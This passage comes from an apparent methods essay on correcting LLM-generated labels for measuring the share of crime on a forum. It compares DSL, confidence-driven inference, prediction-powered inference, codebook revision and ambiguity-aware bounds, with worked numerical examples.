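| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
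| Hate speech | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For emotion, the uncorrected labels gave the estimates closest to the true share, but their 95% intervals contained it only 67% of the time, compared with 94% for DSL. With the two least accurate sets of LLM labels, DSL was barely better than using the expert labels alone.

The 2023 version of DSL corrects labels only when they are the outcome of a regression. It therefore can't correct the Nulled analysis of private messages, where the labels are predictors.

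Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, present confidence-driven inference (CDI), which uses the LLM to help decide which posts experts should read. The LLM is prompted to give the probability that each of its labels is correct. A second model, trained on the expert labels collected so far, uses these probabilities to predict the LLM's errors. Posts with a higher predicted error are more likely to be selected, and the estimate corrects for these unequal chances, much as DSL does. In studies of politeness, political stance and media bias, CDI reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25%.

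For example, suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 posts are near the line between grey and crime, and the LLM misjudges whether a post is criminal for 35% of them, compared with 4% of the rest. The most efficient way to use 500 expert labels is to put about 213 on the posts near the line and 287 on the others. If errors in each direction are about equally common, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from labelling 658 posts chosen at random.

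The method stays unbiased in large samples even when the model's stated confidence is uninformative, but then it saves little work. This may happen with grey posts, since Wang and Li found that a model's confidence in a middle label was a poor indicator of human agreement.

Researchers must also use the weights when they calculate error rates. In the example of the million chatbot conversations, the annotator flagged 2,900, including 900 of the 1,000 criminal ones. If experts read 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations, they will find about 690 false flags among roughly 1,690 harmless conversations. The false positive rate is 41% without weighting and 0.20% with it.

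Even the weighted sample can't show how much the annotator missed. If experts found no criminal conversations among the 1,000 unflagged ones, the estimated prevalence would be 0.09%. If they found one, it would represent 997 conversations and raise the estimate to 0.19%.

Reading only the doubtful posts is worse still, because the others then have no chance of selection.

### How often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions

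In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when researchers skip these corrections and when they use them. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion, by accident or on purpose, because of the choice of model or prompt.

They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 LLMs produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and with LLM labels, and counted the LLM result as wrong if it differed from the human result in statistical significance or direction.

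With GPT-4o, the LLM labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show, and reversed another 4%. The overall risk was 31%, giving equal weight to cases where the human labels showed a difference and cases where they didn't. For the smallest models it was about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels.

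Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. The result from human labels is also an estimate, and a tiny change in the labels can push a borderline difference across the threshold for significance. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But wrong conclusions remained common even for differences far from the threshold, and the accuracy of the labels did not reliably predict them. On one task, labels with an F1 of 96 out of 100 still carried a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion.

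Deliberate manipulation was easy. In 94% of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A researcher who tried several prompts and reported only the last could get the same kind of false result without realizing it.

Baumann and colleagues then added human labels in several ways:

| Method | False findings | Missed differences |
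|---|---|---|
| LLM labels with some human labels substituted, no correction | 30–38% | Fewer than with the corrections |
| 100 human labels alone | About 10% | More than without correction |
| DSL | About as low as with human labels alone | Up to 60 percentage points more than without correction |
| CDI | About 5%, even with only 100 human labels | Up to 60 percentage points more than without correction |

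The corrections miss more real differences because their margins of error account for mistakes in the LLM labels. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of LLM labels as correct, so it finds many differences, both real and false. A corrected analysis still depends heavily on 100 human labels, which are too few to detect a small difference.

With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of the two errors on average, and the overall risk was about 20%. This is surprising because, in theory, good LLM labels should make the corrected estimates more precise. Many of the LLM labels probably weren't good enough to add much, as in Egami and colleagues' results for toxicity. The choice of method also depends on the purpose. Someone estimating the share of crime on a forum needs a small error, while someone announcing that new members commit more crime needs protection against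 false findings.

To get reliable human labels, Baumann and colleagues removed the items on which annotators disagreed. Their results therefore don't show how well the corrections work on ambiguous items.

### Two panels, two corrected rates

The corrections above apply to a grey post as they do to any other if the codebook settles its label. They are harder to apply when the codebook allows two labels, as the Nulled instructions do for explicit offers of stolen logins.

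Suppose a second panel of experts reads the same 500 posts from the earlier example. It agrees with the first panel except on 40 posts offering logins, which it labels crime instead of grey. The LLM had labelled 10 of the 40 as crime. According to the second panel, the LLM wrongly labelled 16 posts as crime and missed 45 that were crime. The correction is now (45 − 16) / 500, or +5.8 points.

| | First panel | Second panel |
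|---|---|---|
| LLM's measured share of crime | 32.25% | 32.25% |
| Correction | −2.2 points | +5.8 points |
| Corrected share | 30% | 38% |
| 95% margin | 2.5 points | 3 points |

The two ranges don't overlap, though the panels read the same posts and neither made a mistake. With ten times as many expert labels, both margins of error would fall below 1 point, but the gap between the estimates would still be 8 points. The correction moves the estimate towards the panel's judgement, and the margin of error doesn't account for the choice of panel.

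A single panel that votes on or discusses its disagreements would produce one of these figures, or one in between, and readers would not see the other. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that accurate expert labels may be impossible to get in some settings.

Researchers could instead pick one expert's label at random for each post, recalculate the share many times and report the spread. Nakamura and colleagues accept this method if each post has one true label and the experts are merely uncertain about it. They argue that if several labels are defensible, the average is a new quantity that depends on how much weight each reading gets. A panel of two strict experts and one lenient one would give a higher share than a panel of one strict expert and two lenient ones, even for the same posts.

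### Bounds for ambiguous posts

Nakamura and colleagues' alternative is to leave the ambiguous posts undecided and calculate the lowest and highest shares they allow. They call these "ambiguity-aware bounds". Let *Y* be 1 for a crime post and 0 for any other, let *A* be 1 for an ambiguous post and 0 for a clear one, and let *N* be the number of posts:

- lower bound = sum of (1 − *A*) × *Y* over all posts, divided by *N*
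- upper bound = lower bound + sum of *A* over all posts, divided by *N*

The lower bound counts only posts that are clearly crime, and the upper bound adds every ambiguous post. If 3,000 of the forum's 10,000 posts are clearly crime and 800 could be either grey or crime, the share of crime is between 30% and 38%. The two panels' figures equal these bounds because the panels disagreed on every ambiguous post and no others.

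The ambiguity bounds are usually much closer together than the loose and strict counts, which on this forum are 30% and 65%. This is because the strict count adds every grey post, including those everyone agrees are grey, while the bounds add only posts that someone could defend labelling criminal. A team that wants bounds on the strict count needs a separate calculation that treats posts as ambiguous if they could be either benign or harmful.

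Several LLMs label all 10,000 forum posts, and researchers treat strong disagreement between the labels as a provisional sign of ambiguity. Reviewers then read a random sample, decide which posts are ambiguous and label the clear ones. As in PPI, researchers correct the total using the difference between the provisional and reviewed figures for the sample.

Suppose the LLMs disagree on 10% of all posts and agree that another 27% are criminal. In a random sample of 500 posts, they disagree on 50 and agree that 135 are criminal. Reviewers find 40 ambiguous posts and 150 clearly criminal ones in the same sample.

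- Lower bound: 27% + (150 − 135) / 500 = 30%
- Ambiguous share: 10% + (40 − 50) / 500 = 8%
- Upper bound: 30% + 8% = 38%

Each bound also has a margin of error from the sample.

The random sample is essential because the models may all agree on a debatable label. Disagreement between repeated runs of one model is an even less reliable sign of ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models ten times on each text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts people disagreed about and 11% of the others, but for Gemma 3-27B the figures were 2% and 1%. A model can therefore label texts very consistently even when people disagree about them, so GPT-4.1's 95% agreement with itself on Nulled doesn't show that few posts there are ambiguous.

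Reviewers can also misjudge whether a post is ambiguous. If they mark a clear post as ambiguous, the bounds only get wider, but if they miss an ambiguous post, the bounds can be too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend marking a post as ambiguous whenever the reviewer can't rule out another defensible label.

### When the bounds are wide

Such a range may be too wide to be useful. If 40% of a forum's posts were ambiguous, the crime share might lie between 10% and 50%.

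Nakamura and colleagues concede that the bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread, and say that researchers should improve the codebook first. But they argue that a narrow estimate can be misleading if it comes from forcing a single label on each text.

One example is a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. The study defines this as using the language of existential threat and treating the issue as a matter for the Security Council. One speech called climate change a grave threat to human survival but didn't mention the Council, so both labels are defensible. Three researchers reviewed 200 random passages, and after one of them did a final check, 24 counted as ambiguous.

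They then estimated how this kind of language varied between countries. Uncorrected LLM labels and DSL both gave fairly precise estimates. The bounds allowed for different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages, which could reverse the direction of the estimated relationship.

This is a good warning, but the bounds are probably wider than necessary. To find the lowest possible result, the method gives each ambiguous passage the label that lowers the result most, and which label does so depends on the country and year of the speech. Two passages with the same wording could therefore get opposite labels because speakers from different countries delivered them, which no codebook would allow. The same problem affects trends, since in the worst case offers of logins could count as crime in 2016 but not in 2015.

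For this reason, researchers who know what kinds of posts are ambiguous should also report the result under each consistent rule for labelling them. On the invented forum, they could say that the crime share is 30% if offers of logins count as grey and 38% if they count as crime. Readers can then choose the rule that fits their purpose. With many kinds of ambiguous posts, the number of combinations grows quickly and the bounds become more useful.

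### Fixing the codebook first

Revising the codebook can remove some of the ambiguity before calculating a correction. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that researchers first label a small random sample themselves, then run several LLMs on more texts and read the ones where the models disagree. Researchers should exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since its disagreements may only reflect poor ability. The process ends when clearer instructions no longer settle the remaining cases.

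A new rule also changes what the labels measure. If the Nulled instructions moved all offers of logins into the crime class, the crime share would rise even if nothing on the forum had changed. Researchers would have to relabel the older posts before comparing years. Nakamura and colleagues warn against instructions such as "code all unclear cases as zero", which can raise agreement but make the labels a worse measure of the concept.

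The reference set should leave out posts used to revise the codebook or prompt. Fang and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how much agreement the study needs. They also suggest including similar numbers of posts from each class, which gives better information about rare classes but means researchers must weight the results to match the forum's class proportions.

For the grey class, the reference set should keep each expert's original label and record whether another label was defensible. It should also use the same unit as the published rate, as in the daily checks that Dobi and colleagues describe.

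### Comparing the options

| Option | What it assumes | Labels it needs | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix with strict and loose counts | Reference labels are right | Expert labels for every class, with counts and sampling method | Uncorrected rates and the direction of errors |
| Rogan–Gladen or matrix inversion | Reference labels are right, and error rates are the same in the new data | Many reference items from each class, which may be reusable | One corrected share per class |
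| Prediction-powered inference | Expert labels are right | A random sample of the same data | One corrected share with a margin |
| Design-based supervised learning | Expert labels are right, and every item has a known chance of selection | A sample that may favour some items | A corrected share, or a regression with the label as outcome |
| Confidence-driven inference | As above; saves work only if the LLM's confidence predicts its errors | Expert labels mostly on doubtful items | A corrected share or regression result |
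| Oversampling boundary items | Every item has a known chance of selection above zero | More expert labels near the line, some elsewhere | More precise error rates and corrections, after weighting |
| Codebook revision | A rule can settle the unclear cases | New labels on items not used for the revision | A rate under the revised definition |
| Ambiguity-aware bounds | Reviewers can recognize ambiguous items | A random sample marked for ambiguity, plus labels from several LLMs | A range |

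Publishing the confusion matrix is the easiest option, because most teams already have the labels. If it includes the number of posts in every cell, readers can calculate the row and column totals and apply their own corrections. Posts with two defensible labels need a separate count.

On Nulled, a new random sample of 500 opening posts would be a large improvement over the existing 100. Two people could each read all 500 in about 17 hours combined, at a minute per post. Even if GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed about whether a post was criminal 17% of the time, PPI would estimate the crime share with a margin of error of less than 4 points, whereas the published accuracy allows any share from 9% to 43%. If the readers also decided that 10% of the posts could be either grey or crime, the estimate would be a range about 10 points wide, plus that margin. Reading more posts would reduce the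 margin but not the 10-point range.
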